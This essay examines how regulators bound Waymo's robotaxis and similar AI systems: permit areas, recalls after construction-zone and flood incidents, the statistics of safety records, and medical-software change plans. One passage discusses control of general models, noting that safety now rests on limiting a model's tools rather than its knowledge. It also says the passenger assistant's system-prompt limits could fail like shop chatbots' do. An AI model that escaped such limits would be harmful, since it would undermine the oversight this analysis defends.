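Waymo began driverless tests in Phoenix in 2017. A year later it received California's first permit to test cars with no safety operator in the driver's seat (Automotive Fleet, *California Approves Waymo's Autonomous Vehicle Testing*, 2018). The cars could drive day and night, on roads with speed limits up to 65 miles per hour, within an area shaded on a map. The first driverless service open to the public began in Phoenix in 2020. California's Department of Motor Vehicles then gave Waymo and its rival Cruise permits to charge for their services (California DMV, 2021).

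In California, the DMV decides whether automated cars may use public roads, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) regulates the passenger service. CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) records how the area for paid driverless rides grew.

| Area added | DMV approval | CPUC approval |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco and part of San Mateo County | By December 2022 | 10 August 2023 |
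| Parts of the Los Angeles area, more of the San Francisco Peninsula | 11 January 2024 | 1 March 2024 |
| More of the Peninsula, including San José | 17 March 2025 | 19 May 2025 |
| More of Northern and Southern California, including San Diego and Sacramento | 21 November 2025 | 14 August 2026 |

For each extension, Waymo had to describe the new domain to the DMV, supply the required information and certifications, and satisfy the agency that the cars posed no unreasonable risk. The last extension also covered a new vehicle, the Ojai. The CPUC reviewed Waymo's plan for protecting passengers, including how riders find the right car and how staff respond to a hostile person outside it, but did not judge the driving again. In May 2026, CPUC staff asked for more information about unaccompanied children and large disruptions, and approved the plan three months later.

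The permit process gave people an obvious moment to object, which function creep, as Koops defines it, does not. The CPUC received 29 responses in favour of the latest extension and two protests, both from San Diego. San Diego's transit agency argued that local governments should have a say. Staff rejected the protests because the commission had already decided against giving cities a veto. Airports have more power than cities because they control access to their own roads. In September 2025, San Francisco's airport issued Waymo a permit that required testing with a person at the wheel before any passengers could ride.

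Apart from its geographic boundary, the approved domain has few limits left. Waymo's *Statement and Map of Operational Design Domain* (2026) includes all road types a taxi might use, speed limits, hours, rain and fog. It excludes driverless operation only when snow or ice widely covers the road. Waymo sets tighter limits of its own within this domain and can change them at any time. For example, freeways had been in the approved domain since at least March 2025, but Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public only that November, around San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix.

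Snow may not stay excluded for long. Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) says the cars could already handle rain, fog, sandstorms and freezing temperatures, and that the company was working on snow. In July 2026 Waymo announced that it would offer rides in Las Vegas, San Diego, Tampa and Denver, where it snows often (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Waymo to offer driverless rides in four more US cities*).

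Other states require less than California. Arizona, for example, relies mainly on companies to certify that their cars meet its requirements. Waymo offered driverless rides in five cities in November 2025 and in about 15 a year later. In October 2026 it added nearly 250 square miles of coverage in five markets within a week (Lambert 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

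### How much a clean record proves

By February 2026 Waymo's cars had driven nearly 200 million miles without a human driver. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the company claims its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer crashes that cause injuries than human drivers. Such large differences over so many miles are a good reason to let the service grow.

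A company applying for its first permit has a much shorter record. Under rules that the DMV approved in April 2026, it must complete 50,000 miles of testing with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before it can apply to deploy ordinary cars (Fredly (2026), in *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*). Suppose a dangerous failure has probability *p* in each mile. The chance of seeing none in *n* miles is

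(1 − *p*)^*n*

The chance of driving *n* miles without the failure falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. After 50,000 miles without it, we can be 95% confident only that it happens less than once in about 17,000 miles. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied the same calculation to deaths. A fleet would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate was no higher than that of American drivers, which was about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

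The test mileage can therefore reveal common faults, but rare ones will appear only in service. An excellent average can also hide a weakness in a newly added part of the domain. Most of Waymo's 200 million miles presumably came from ordinary streets, because its freeway service had been open to the public for only about three months. Crash statistics also omit cases where a car drives into a closed lane but hits nothing.

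### Closed lanes and flooded streets

In April 2026, Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past signs marking freeway ramps as closed and into construction zones, once on 11 April and five times on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars learned about planned closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a filing with the federal road safety regulator, the software had failed to recognise the construction zone, had given too much weight to avoiding other hazards, or both.

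Waymo again restricted freeway driving and recalled 3,871 vehicles. The recall was a software update that made the cars better at recognising construction zones and made them slow down when they might be in one. Freeway driving began to resume on 25 June.

On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered a closed construction area on US Route 101, south of San Francisco. The next day, another Waymo tried to get past highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. On 11 November, the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in California, calling them an "imminent hazard" to the public. According to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026), the DMV noted that the restrictions and fixes after May had not ended the problem.

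The order will last until Waymo shows that it has corrected the faults, and the DMV has given no date for a decision. Waymo said the Route 101 incident involved no collisions or injuries. It also stopped freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the DMV has no authority, and kept serving ordinary streets everywhere it operates.

Flooding exposed a similar weakness. On 20 April an empty Waymo in San Antonio reached a flooded stretch of a road with a 40-mile-per-hour limit. It slowed but did not stop, and the water swept it away, The Washington Times (2026) reports. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles. Pending a permanent software fix, it tightened its weather limits and updated its maps, according to The Next Web (2026).

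On 18 November several Waymos got stuck on flooded streets in San Francisco and caused traffic jams, so the company suspended its service there (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026) reports that five days later the company stopped Bay Area rides before the next storms arrived. The second time, people used a weather forecast to make a decision that the cars could not yet make reliably.

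No car left its permitted area on the map in any of these incidents. The problems arose at boundaries that move and that the software has to recognise visually, such as a row of cones or the edge of a flood. California's approved domain includes all rain, so protection against flooded streets had to come from Waymo's narrower limits rather than the permit.

### Broad knowledge inside a car that only drives

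Waymo's permit doesn't limit what its software learns. In *EMMA* (2024), Waymo researchers Hwang, Xu and colleagues fine-tuned Gemini, Google's general model, to drive. Gemini was trained on a large collection of text, though Michaud and colleagues remarked in 2025 that self-driving cars don't need one. The fine-tuned model receives camera images, along with the route instructions and the car's recent positions as text, and writes the positions the car should take next, also as text.

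Training EMMA on several tasks together, such as planning a path and finding other vehicles, worked better than training it on each alone. But EMMA was a research model that could handle only a few images at a time, needed a lot of computing power, and could not use radar or *lidar*, which measures distances with laser light.

General models have since gained a more direct role in the taxis' driving software. In *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving*, published in December 2025, Waymo describes a large driving model with a component that it trained using Gemini. The component is for rare scenes that take some general knowledge to understand, such as a burning vehicle in the road. Waymo then distills the large model into smaller ones that can run in a car.

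The company's simulator draws on even broader training data. Waymo (2026) explains in *The Waymo World Model* that most companies train their simulators only on data from their own cars, so the simulators learn little about events those cars never encountered. Waymo instead started with Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive scenes and was trained on an extremely large and varied set of videos. Waymo then trained it further to produce lidar data as well as camera images. Engineers can now change a recorded drive by altering the car's actions or the road layout, or by describing new weather in words, and they can generate scenes that include a tornado or an elephant.

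One of the examples published in February, two months before the accident in San Antonio, was a flooded suburban street. Being able to simulate a hazard evidently doesn't mean the cars already respond to it correctly.

Not all of this knowledge reaches the software in the car. The simulator stays in a data centre, and the driving software learns only from the simulated drives. The component trained with Gemini is a more direct route, because a small model distilled from it might keep some knowledge unrelated to driving, as the pruned Llama model may have done. But the software in the car can still only steer, brake, accelerate and signal, and extra knowledge does not change the area on the permit.

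So the restrictions on use and outputs have held while the models' knowledge has broadened. This weakens one argument for the safety of such cars. The Singapore Consensus classed even a superhuman self-driving car as a negligible risk for loss of control because it could only drive. Waymo's taxis can still only drive, but this now depends more on what engineers connect the model to and less on what the model has learned. If engineers gave a driving model built on Gemini a web browser and an email account, they could no longer rely much on its ignorance of the wider world to keep it safe.

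Waymo has also tested Gemini as an assistant for passengers. TechCrunch reported in December 2025 that a system prompt found in the code of Waymo's app let the assistant adjust the temperature and lighting but not the route. The assistant also had to present itself as separate from the driving software. This is the same kind of restriction used on shop chatbots, and it may fail in the same ways. A failure would matter much less if the assistant is not connected to the steering.

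### Medical software that changes under a plan

American regulators can let medical software learn from new data without reconsidering its purpose. Normally, a company must apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) again if it changes an authorised device in a way that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. Since Congress changed the law in December 2022, the company can submit a *predetermined change control plan* with its original application. The plan lists the intended changes, explains how the company will make and test each one, and assesses the risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application, provided the device keeps its intended use. For example, a company could use images from new scanners to retrain a program that looks for collapsed lungs on X-rays, but it could not use the plan to make the program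 look for cancer.

Utah is instead keeping the task fixed and loosening supervision in a pilot for prescriptions. In October 2026 it began letting an AI from Nolla Health issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, as Becker's Hospital Review reports in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*. The AI can choose only from a short list of skin treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample. By the calculation above, 500 patients without a serious error would rule out only error rates higher than about 1 in 170. That may be acceptable for acne creams, but the schedule would be much too short for a drug that can kill.

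### Why regulators can enforce these limits

An inspector can check whether a taxi crossed a line on a map or whether a prescription was on the list much more easily than the purpose of a police officer's plate search. California has started to turn some of its vaguer driving limits into lines on a map. Rules from April 2026 let emergency officials send a company an electronic boundary, and the company must direct its cars to leave or avoid that area within two minutes (California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*).

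It also helps that one company is responsible for the whole fleet. Waymo owns every car in the construction-zone recall, so it could update all of those in driverless service in two weeks without contacting other owners. Flock, by contrast, depends on thousands of police departments to supervise their own officers, and the developer of an open-weight model can't recall copies of it.

A regulator can also withdraw a permit quickly. The DMV acted five days after the second incident in November, and Waymo lost access to roads it wanted to use. A taxi company has to keep satisfying the agency that licenses it, whereas regulators may not be able to enforce a rule such as Europe's purpose limitation until somebody discovers a breach. Waymo also stopped freeway rides in other states, which suggests that losing one permit can affect a company's conduct well beyond the area the permit covers.

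California has repeatedly widened the area where Waymo may run driverless taxis, and each time the evidence from the old area covered only part of what regulators needed to know about the new one. But Waymo can add training data or use a larger model without changing the permitted area, so in that respect the restriction is stable. An agency has to approve any change to the area in public.

The arrangement would be harder to maintain if Waymo no longer owned the cars. In 2025 Waymo and Toyota said they would explore using the technology in privately owned vehicles. A regulator that wanted to ban these cars from freeways would have to rely on the manufacturer keeping control of software it had already sold, or on thousands of owners obeying the order.
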